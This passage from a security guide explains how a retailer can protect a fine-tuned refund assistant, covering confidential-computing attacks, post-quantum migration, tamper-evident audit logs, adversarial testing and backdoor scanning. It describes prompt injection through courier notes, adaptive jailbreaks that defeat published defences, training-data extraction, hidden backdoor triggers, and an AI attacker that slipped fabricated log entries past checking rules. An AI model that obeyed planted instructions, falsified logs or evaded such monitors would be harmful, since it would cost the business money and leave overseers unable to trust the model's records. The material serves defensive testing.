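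In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger attack that uses a device built from $159 in parts. TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, but DDRop makes the memory silently discard selected updates. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel's system, the researchers could start a virtual machine with any software they liked and make its signed report show the measurement of a trusted one. In the retailer's case, the key service would find a match in step 5 and send the adapter's key to the attacker.

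DDRop requires one brief visit to the machine and control of its software. This makes it impractical for most criminals, and *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres resist such attacks better. But a cloud company's own technician could carry it out, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such insiders.

*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets a malicious cloud operator read protected memory or forge valid reports without physical access. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research on another weakness, in which a customer's computer checked a genuine server but then sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

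Confidential computing is a reasonable extra layer for the retailer if the measured overhead is low, because it makes casual snooping by a cloud administrator much harder. However, it is a poor reason to drop another control. The retailer should configure its key service to check where a request comes from as well as the contents of the attestation report.

### Preparing to replace encryption methods

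Most encrypted connections and digital signatures rely on public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break them, so NIST has standardised post-quantum methods designed to resist one. In late 2026, AI added to the pressure to switch to these methods.

On 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, the structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The results included a new quantum attack. A group of outside cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that are already impractical. They expected the attack to improve, but recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum standards because quantum computers could far more easily break the methods being replaced.

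Two days later, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office about discoveries that American AI companies had disclosed, which affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that point to 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

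On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned switch, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and called for a reassessment of how long the older methods will last. Soghoian notes that NIST's stated confidence seems to concern only the published research, and that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. This timetable will affect the plans in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published only in October.

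Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order in June requires US agencies to use post-quantum methods in their most important systems for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and to complete the whole switch by 2035. For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

These deadlines do not bind the retailer, but the same order makes sense for it. An eavesdropper can record encrypted chats today and decrypt them years later, so a later upgrade will not protect chats that have already been recorded. If chats stay sensitive for five years and the switch takes two, the current method must resist attack for seven years. A forged signature harms the retailer only if its systems still accept the old signature method when someone learns to forge signatures. The retailer should therefore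 upgrade customer connections first, using a hybrid of an old method and a post-quantum one so that an eavesdropper has to break both. The stored files are less urgent if the retailer encrypts them with a method such as AES with 256-bit keys, which quantum computers threaten much less.

The new methods may also need replacing. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. The retailer can gain this ability by labelling every encrypted file and signature with its method and key version, and by having all its programs call one shared encryption library. The library also needs a list of permitted methods, or an attacker could change a label to name a method that is already broken.

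Soghoian warns that a rushed switch can take important systems down. The retailer can rehearse the switch by changing the method in its development environment and timing how long it takes to get every program working again. If a program fails because someone wrote the old method directly into its code, it is much better to find out during the rehearsal.

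## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

Permissions limit what a data engineer's account can do. After an incident, the retailer also has to find out what the account did, and may have to convince an auditor who doesn't trust the retailer. It therefore needs an audit trail, a protected record of who or what took each action, on which artifact, and when. ETSI requires developers to create one that covers models, datasets and prompts, but leaves most of the details to them.

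### What to record

| Stage | What to record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hash of each dataset version; who proposed and who approved each change | Which adapters learned from the bad records? |
| Training | Training code version, settings, hashes of the packages, base model and finished adapter | Can engineers repeat this run? |
| Testing | Hash of the test questions, scores, who ran the test | Did this exact adapter pass, and on which questions? |
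| Release | Each approval, with the hash of the approved file; each change to the system prompt | What changed on the day refunds rose? |
| Access | Logins, tokens issued or refused, changes to permissions | What else did the stolen account open? |
| Use | Customer's message, tool calls and their results, reply | Why did the assistant pay this refund? |

All log entries from a training run should share a unique run number, as aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests, so that engineers can reconstruct how they made an adapter. The retailer should also keep a specific log of prompt changes, which ETSI recommends but doesn't require. These changes are easy to forget because editing a sentence doesn't feel like releasing software.

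The access entries should contain each token's identifier and never the token itself. Otherwise, anyone who can read the log can use the token until it expires.

### One refund as a complete record

Here is an invented record of a refund, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,210,377 |
| Time | 18 November 2026, 14:02:31 UTC |
| Request ID | req-7f3a91 |
| Release number | 46 |
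| Adapter hash | 9c41…e07b |
| System prompt | Version 31, hash 2d80…51fa |
| Customer and session | c-58d2, s-90417 |
| Customer's message | Encrypted text; hash b6e3…0c94 |
| Assistant's request | Refund €34.90 on order 60418827 |
| Checks | Order belongs to customer: yes. Within €50 cap: yes. Within order price: yes. Within daily ceiling: yes |
| Human approval | Not required |
| Credential | Token t-3318, expires 14:10 |
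| Result | Paid, reference p-771205 |
| Assistant's reply | Encrypted text; hash 47aa…d312 |
| Previous record's hash | e15c…88b0 |
| This record's hash | 03f7…6a2d |

The release number links the request to the exact model version. The log entry for release 46 lists the hashes of the base model, adapter, system prompt and server software. The assistant's name and the date would not be enough to identify the version, because 52 adapters a year share the name and two adapters may answer customers at the same time while the retailer is introducing a new one. Each server should therefore record the release it has actually loaded.

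*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an expired proposal for an internet standard, would have the server sign every output together with hashes of the request and the weights. Someone who kept a reply could later check which model version it was attributed to. However, an intruder who controls the server could still sign false values.

The request ID also appears in the refund system's own log, so staff can match the two records. The amount and order number are just as important. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard on agent identity requires logging the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A retailer that logged only the fields the draft requires would know that the assistant had requested a refund, but not the amount or the order number.

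The record keeps the assistant's request separate from the result, because the refund system may reject the request. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) similarly separates the proposed action, the checks, the approval, the execution and the effects. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between models, may contain private information and may be covered by a provider's ban on logging. The retailer loses little by leaving it out too, since a model's explanation for a refund is weak evidence that the refund was due.

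### How a hash chain exposes changes

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before.

1. The logging program combines record 1 with a fixed starting value and computes their hash, h₁.
2. It combines record 2 with h₁ and computes h₂.
3. It continues in the same way, so that for record number i, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), where H is the hash function and rᵢ is the record's contents.

If an intruder changes €34.90 to €4.90 in record 2, a checking program that recomputes the chain gets a different h₂. This doesn't match the value stored in record 3, so the program reports a break there.

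An intruder who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every later hash. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured hash-chained recording at about 44,600 records a second on one processor core. At that speed, the intruder could rewrite 180 million of the retailer's records, about six months' worth, in 67 minutes, and the forged chain would pass every internal check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, acknowledges that only comparison with a hash stored elsewhere can expose such a rewrite.

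The last record in a chain is also vulnerable, because no later record contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-record log. Checking the chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final record. It couldn't reveal a fork, in which someone keeps two internally valid versions of the log and shows them to different people. The researchers detected all ten forks by comparing the logs with hashes they had published earlier.

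### Checking one record among a million

An auditor checking one refund against the latest hash in a simple chain might have to process every later record. A day's log of a million 8-kilobyte records takes up 8 gigabytes, nearly all of it about other customers.

A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The logging program hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left. Eight records produce eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

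To check record 3 of the eight, the auditor needs the record, the root and three other hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and compares the final value with the root. If someone has changed record 3, the values differ.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the check. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 hashes are enough for a million records, and at 32 bytes each they total 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. The same calculation gives 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, for a log of that size, so a real system may need more than the minimum, but the proof is still very small.

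The retailer can build a new tree every minute, covering about 700 requests on average, and send the root to its outside auditor. If each root also incorporates the previous one, a missing batch will be obvious. An intruder who takes over the log can still alter the current minute's records unnoticed, but any older records they change won't match the auditor's roots. The retailer could also publish the roots in a transparency log, an append-only public record.

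### False and missing entries

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can stop a program from writing a false record, or reveal an event that nobody logged.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

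Records can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program, and the records still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

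Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority among three people, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Zhao gives a short proof that a log cannot establish its own completeness. Suppose that on one day at the retailer, the assistant makes two permitted refunds and logs both. On another possible day, it makes the same two refunds and a third, forbidden one that it doesn't log. The logs are identical, so no method that reads only the log can tell the days apart. Hashes and signatures don't help, because the third refund never entered the log.

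*Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions and claims that an auditor can verify that its log is complete without trusting the operator. By Zhao's reasoning, this can hold only for actions that pass through the system's own checks.

The retailer therefore needs a second record from a program that the assistant doesn't control. The refund system, which the payments team runs, already keeps one. Each night, a program can compare the two records of the day's 300 or so refunds. If a payment has no matching assistant record, either something went unlogged or someone else used the connection. If the assistant's record shows a payment that the refund system never made, that record is false.

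Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison with a separate log of the messages between harness and model. Their rules, fixed beforehand, caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In 15 of the unaltered records, the rules correctly flagged replies that SWE-agent itself had dropped. An AI attacker that knew the rules then found a gap: all 35 of its fabrications that reused a genuine sentence passed. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

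These tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Refunds should be easier to compare, because they have exact amounts and order numbers.

The second record should also show what happened, independently of what the assistant was told. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues set the harness to report to the model that a failed software test had passed. The message log contained the same false result, but a separate log of the programs that ran exposed it in all 11 cases. For the retailer, the equivalent is to check refunds against actual payments.

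Zhao also recommends specifying what a claim covers and what would settle it before anyone looks at the records. Suppose the retailer wants to show that its assistant refunded no more than €50 at a time in October. It should name the version of the refund policy, the dates, the logs to use, who writes them and the rule for deciding. A single €60 refund by the assistant disproves the claim. To support it, the retailer needs a complete payment log with no refund above €50. If an hour of that log is missing and the rest shows no violation, nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

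Approvals need independent records too. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm", but the server that grants permissions has no matching approval. If the retailer lets staff approve larger refunds, it should take the record of each approval, including the exact order and amount, from the approval system's log rather than from the assistant's report.

### Separate administrators and an outside copy

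The retailer should keep the log in a separate account, managed by an administrator with no other role in the pipeline, so that a password like the one stolen in the Monday attack does not also give access to the log. The pipeline's programs can add records but cannot read, change or delete them. The log administrator cannot change datasets or adapters. Dai and colleagues used separate database accounts for their two logs and allowed each test machine to connect only through the logging program. No other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs.

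Two dishonest administrators could still work together, and an intruder might steal both passwords. The retailer should therefore copy each minute's records to another company's write-once storage, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file before a set date. It should store the records there as well as the roots, because a root can prove that someone changed a record but cannot be used to restore the original.

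A company that uses a model over the internet may also be able to check its log against the model provider's records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their own log exactly. The retailer runs its own model, so it has no provider's records to check, but its bank keeps a record of refunds that nobody at the retailer can alter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that nobody can rely on what a logging machine writes after an intruder takes control of it. Keeping an outside copy of the log does not make those entries true. Investigators have to estimate when the takeover happened and look for other evidence of anything after that.

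The retailer also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. If refunds continue, an attacker can fill the log's disk and then act without leaving a record. The refund system should not pay until the log has stored the request. Ordinary questions are less risky, so the assistant can keep answering them and save the records to send to the log later.

These protections are easy to test. A pipeline administrator should try to delete a record, and the log administrator should try to overwrite one in the outside copy. Both attempts should fail. Someone should then alter a record in a test copy of the log and confirm that the checking program detects the change.

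### Storage and measured costs

One million daily requests at 8 kilobytes each add 8 gigabytes a day, or 1.44 terabytes over 180 days. The outside copy doubles that to 2.88 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The retailer should store each version of the system prompt once and refer to it by number, because copying a 6-kilobyte prompt into every record would add another 6 gigabytes a day.

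Making the log tamper-evident adds little to the cost. The last column of the table assumes one record per request.

| What the researchers measured | Result | At one million records a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: recording time | 48 millionths of a second per record, against 20 for a plain log | 48 seconds of computing |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues: record size | 512 bytes, against 272 for a plain log | 512 megabytes |
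| Bindschaedler and colleagues: publishing a hash for every 100 records | $2.30 per 100,000 records | $23 |
| *AuditWeave*: hash-chained recording | 44,600 records a second | 22 seconds of computing |
| Dai and colleagues: separate log of all messages | 1.08 times the size of the first log; 2.78 times as they stored it | 8.6 or 22 gigabytes |

The protection itself added about 27 millionths of a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 as added time, but a plain log already took 20. Closing a batch and preparing its hash for publication took about 30 thousandths of a second, and a program can do this in the background. *AuditWeave* found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an entry to a simple list. The ratio is large because adding to a list takes almost no time, and the recording still takes far less time than a language model takes to answer.

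The $23 is for publishing on a low-cost blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. This figure combines measured usage with assumed prices. Publishing directly on the main Ethereum blockchain would cost about $69,000 a day at the assumed prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The retailer can agree on an outside auditor beforehand, so it doesn't need a blockchain.

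The hashing results are convincing because the operations are simple and well understood. But most of the results come from artificial workloads on single machines, so the retailer should still measure its own log at its busiest hour.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the AI Act set the main logging duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and who verified the results.

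It doesn't mention hash chains, separate administrators or outside copies. Zhao reports that two standards meant to cover AI logging in more detail, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

Article 19 requires a high-risk system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the text). The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such a system. If the retailer's assistant were high-risk, the retailer would probably have both duties. Automatically deleting the logs after 180 days would be too early, because six calendar months can last 184 days.

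The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, left the wording of all three articles unchanged. It also confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act.

That law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long it may keep the data. Investigators would rather keep every word, because nobody knows in advance which phrase is a backdoor's trigger.

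Articles 19 and 26 partly settle the conflict, because their six-month minimum doesn't apply where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the minimum covers only high-risk systems. The refund assistant probably isn't one, so the retailer can't use the AI Act to justify keeping chats for six months. The retailer needs its own reason, such as investigating fraud, and a retention period that fits it.

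### Protecting the chats in the log

| Approach | What investigators can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full logging | Everything | One stolen copy exposes every chat |
| Redaction before storage | Chats without names, addresses or card numbers | Software misses some personal details and may delete the trigger phrase |
| Encrypted content with restricted keys | Selected chats in full, after two people approve | Losing the keys destroys the evidence, and stealing them exposes it |

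Encryption with restricted keys suits the retailer best. The retailer can encrypt the messages and replies, and leave release numbers, amounts and check results readable for everyday monitoring. It should remove card numbers before encrypting, because nobody investigating the assistant needs them. The readable part also needs protection, since a customer number and a list of refunds are still personal data.

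*Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes, so that someone can later reveal a value and prove that it is the original. Short values need extra care because an ordinary computer can quickly try every possibility, such as all 100 million eight-digit order numbers. The logging program should therefore add a long random value before hashing and store the random value with the encrypted text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues give every record its own encryption key, so a company can let an auditor read three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Their program calculates each key from a shared batch key. If a customer asks the company to erase their data, deleting that customer's keys isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate them. Destroying the batch key would erase every other customer's records in the batch too. The company should instead give each customer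 a separate random key.

The retailer can then erase chats even from write-once storage, where it cannot delete the files, by destroying the customer's key so that nobody can read the encrypted text. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain still passes its checks after an erasure because it covers fingerprints of the content, not the encrypted text itself. Erasure works only if the retailer keeps customer keys out of the write-once copy and also deletes them from its backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps data and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

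Different records also need different retention periods. In the Monday attack, six weeks passed between the first poisoned adapter and the analyst's discovery, so deleting chats after 30 days would have destroyed some of the evidence. Ninety days would have been enough. Records of dataset changes, approvals and releases are far smaller and contain little about customers, so the retailer can keep them as long as it keeps the dataset manifests.

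The retailer can test the arrangement with an invented customer. It should log a few chats, erase them, and then try to read them from the main log, the outside copy and a restored backup. All three attempts should fail, and the hash chain should still pass its checks.

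## Testing the system by attacking it

Adversarial testing means attacking one's own system to find failures before others do. It differs from erasing an invented customer's chats, which tests the retailer's system when nobody is trying to cheat it. The retailer's testers try to get money, customer records or false statements out of the assistant. They work on a copy of the live system with invented customers. The retailer keeps the testers' chats out of the training data because next month's adapter might otherwise learn from the attacks.

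### From threats to test cases

The retailer turns each row of its threat table into an attack for testers to try. Before testing starts, it writes down how many attempts the testers will make, what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. Teams that set the limit after seeing the results can usually find a reason to dismiss a few failures, such as four in 300.

| Threat | What testers attempt | Pass mark |
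|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into an undue refund | 300 chats with the full system | It pays none |
| Text that the assistant looks up contains hidden instructions | 300 chats about orders with planted courier notes | The assistant follows none |
| A customer extracts training records | 3,000 questions to the adapter alone and 3,000 through the chat | None of 50 planted codes appears |
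| A person or program exceeds its permissions | Every forbidden action in the permissions table, by every route | All fail |
| The model contains a backdoor | A scan, then tests on the live setup | Nobody finds a phrase that changes refund decisions |

To check the list for gaps, the retailer can compare it with *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and by how long they take to work. It argues that a control in one part cannot detect an attack confined to another, so each part needs its own tests. The survey found no benchmark in the 116 papers it covers for attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger, so the retailer has to write those tests itself, for example by planting harmless marked chats and checking whether any reach the training set.

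Testers first attack the model with its tools disconnected and record which refunds it would have requested. Then they repeat the attacks with the order database and refund system attached. Suppose the model requests an undue refund in 12 of 300 attempts, and the refund system blocks all 12 because they break its rules. The retailer has lost nothing, but other undue refunds could get through. For example, a €40 refund on the customer's own order would pass every check even if the goods arrived undamaged. Testers can also use the 12 requests as a baseline for the next adapter. If that adapter leads to 60 such requests, something went wrong in training, even if no money left the company.

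Testers learn little about the refund system itself from twelve blocked requests. It is ordinary code, so they can skip the model and send it awkward requests directly, and a dozen of these tests can teach them more than a thousand chats. They can request a refund of €50.01, a second refund on a fully refunded order, or two refunds for one order at the same moment.

### Hidden instructions, leaked records and misused permissions

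When the assistant looks up an order, it may read a note typed by the courier as well as the customer's message. If someone hides an instruction in that note, an honest customer who asks about a parcel could receive a link to a fake payment page. The refund cap would not prevent this. Testers should plant instructions in every field that an outsider can write to, and count a failure whenever the assistant acts on one, even if no money moves.

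Models can also repeat their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often reproduced examples from their fine-tuning data, especially the poisoned ones.

To test for this, the retailer can add 50 invented customer records to its training data, each with a random eight-digit code, and list them in the manifest so that nobody mistakes them for poisoned data. A random eight-digit guess has a one in two million chance of matching one of the 50 codes, so a code that appears in an answer almost certainly came from the training data. Testers should question the adapter directly, as someone who stole the file could, and also through the customer chat. The chat server should strip special markers out of customers' messages, and testers should check this separately.

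To test permissions, the retailer gives testers a working login for each role and has them try everything in the "may not" column. They should also try combining permitted actions, because a data engineer with a second account from an old job might be able to approve their own change.

### What a clean result proves

If the assistant fails on 1% of attacks, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A clean run of 300 therefore makes a failure rate above about 1% unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. In general, the 95% upper bound after n clean attempts is the value of p that solves

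(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and 3 ÷ n is a close approximation when n is large.

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 32 independent attempts has a 27.5% chance (1 − 0.99³²) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on failure rate | Attacker's chance in 32 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 97% | Almost 100% |
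| 300 | About 1% | 27.5% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 3.2% | 63% |

Whether 300 attempts are enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. The retailer expects people to try to trick the assistant about ten times a day. At a 1% failure rate and €50 per failure, it would lose about €1,800 a year, which it may decide to accept. One leaked home address could do more harm than that loss, so the retailer should run more attempts when testing anything that involves personal data. It can also limit how often an attacker can try, for example by sending a customer to a human after three refused refund requests.

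The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. The retailer may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one idea than from a single attempt. Repeating the test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A system with a 1% failure rate passes a 300-attempt test 4.9% of the time, but if the team runs the test ten times and keeps the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 39%. The retailer should record every run and repeat a failed test only after changing something.

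The bound also applies only to the mix of attacks the testers used, whereas real attackers change their mix by dropping attacks that fail and refining those that nearly work.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes to adapt attacks to the defence being tested. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but those evaluations often used fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

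The researchers' automated attacks worked in a loop. A program suggested a message, measured how close the message came to succeeding, and used the result to write better ones. In some experiments a language model suggested the changes, and in others the researchers trained the attacking model on its successes. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
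|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for attacks | 71% |
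| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A retailer that ran only these attacks would have thought it had solved prompt injection.

The adapted attackers had advantages that a customer would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see the suspicion score each filter gave a message. The success rates also count attacks that the researchers had refined over many tries, so they don't predict how often a single message would work. But the attack on MELON reached a 76% success rate without knowledge of the defence, and the people in the competition succeeded in every case tested, even with limited information and feedback. The successful messages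 often looked harmless, so filters could not easily block them without also blocking honest users.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. But the pattern continued in 2026, when an AI attacker with access to Dai and colleagues' log-checking rules found a way around them.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The retailer can use one, but it should set the refund cap as if the filter didn't exist.

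### Choosing testers and fixing what they find

On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people took part, so this isn't a fair comparison between one program and one person. It suggests that the retailer needs a variety of testers more than one brilliant tester. It could run an automated search first and then hire several outsiders with different backgrounds, such as a fraud investigator, a security tester and a former support agent.

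The testers should know how the defences work. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone works out the secret. The retailer should hand over the system prompt, the refund rules and a description of any filter. The people who built the assistant should try to break it first, because they know its weak points, but neither they nor the company that sold the filter should decide whether it passes. Paying testers for each distinct failure gives them a reason to keep looking after the first one.

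An AI judge shouldn't make the final decision about whether an attack succeeded either. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to score attacks can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. For refunds, the retailer's payment log is a better check because it shows whether the test system paid.

When testers find a failure, the engineers should fix its cause. Suppose the assistant obeys a courier note that begins "Notice from head office". A good fix is to give the assistant only the delivery status and time, which come from fixed lists, and leave out the courier's free text. This is better than blocking the phrase, because a tester could write "Message from the manager" instead. After the fix, the tester who found the problem should try variations on it.

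Each failure also becomes a regression test, a saved case that the retailer reruns on every release to check that an old fault hasn't returned. The engineers should keep some of these cases out of the training data. If they train the adapter on all of them, it may learn the answers without getting better at resisting new attacks. MetaSecAlign's results show how much worse a model can do on new attacks than on those it was trained on.

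### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

A backdoor can stay hidden even when the retailer runs far more than 300 tests. If the trigger is a three-word phrase made from 10,000 common words, there are a trillion possible phrases. A retailer testing a million messages a day, each containing 50 of these phrases, would need about 55 years to try each phrase once. Ordinary customer messages are also unlikely to reveal the trigger. If the phrase occurs in one message in a million, 5,000 sample questions have a 0.5% chance of including it.

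Researchers and hobbyists have run into the same difficulty. The blogger zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion weights each. An automated assistant sent the models a diverse set of prompts but didn't find the triggers. The security company AISLE, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, tested backdoored models that gave malicious output every time on one topic but behaved normally on every other task.

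Poisoned models can also earn normal benchmark scores, as Hu and colleagues found, and the trigger need not be a phrase at all. The possibilities affect how the retailer should set up its tests:

- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers backdoors that need two phrases, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. Testers should use the retailer's real system prompt.
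- *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers scattered in pieces across a conversation, which tests of single messages would miss. It also cites a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates. The retailer should therefore test the base model again after adding its own adapter.
- Eisenbarth (2026), in *FloatDoor*, describes a backdoor in a 4-billion-weight model that is active only on a chosen type of hardware, whatever the user writes. It exploits tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic. Tests on a cheap development machine could miss it, so the final tests should run on the same kind of server as the live assistant.

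### How Microsoft's scanner works

A scanner examines the model to find the trigger, so that testers don't have to guess it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often writes out some of its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
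2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across those outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is the average, over several questions, of

γA + δE + ζD

A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate text while it processes the question. E measures how varied the model's answer could be, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each measure. The model handles a real trigger almost separately from the question and gives the attacker's answer with great confidence, so all three measures tend to fall and low scores are suspicious.

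The researchers tested two backdoors. One made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the other made it write insecure code.

| Model | Fixed sentence: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
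| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from a public library, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

For the fixed sentence, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula for clean results, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, which would give the retailer about 11 false alarms a year from 52 clean weekly adapters.

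The 88% figure also calls for caution. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, so they test only one backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on their own models, both detected fewer backdoors than their developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner could likewise detect fewer backdoors in other people's models.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so a scanner that recovers only half the phrase can still expose the model. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and the researchers didn't test the scanner on a model trained this way.

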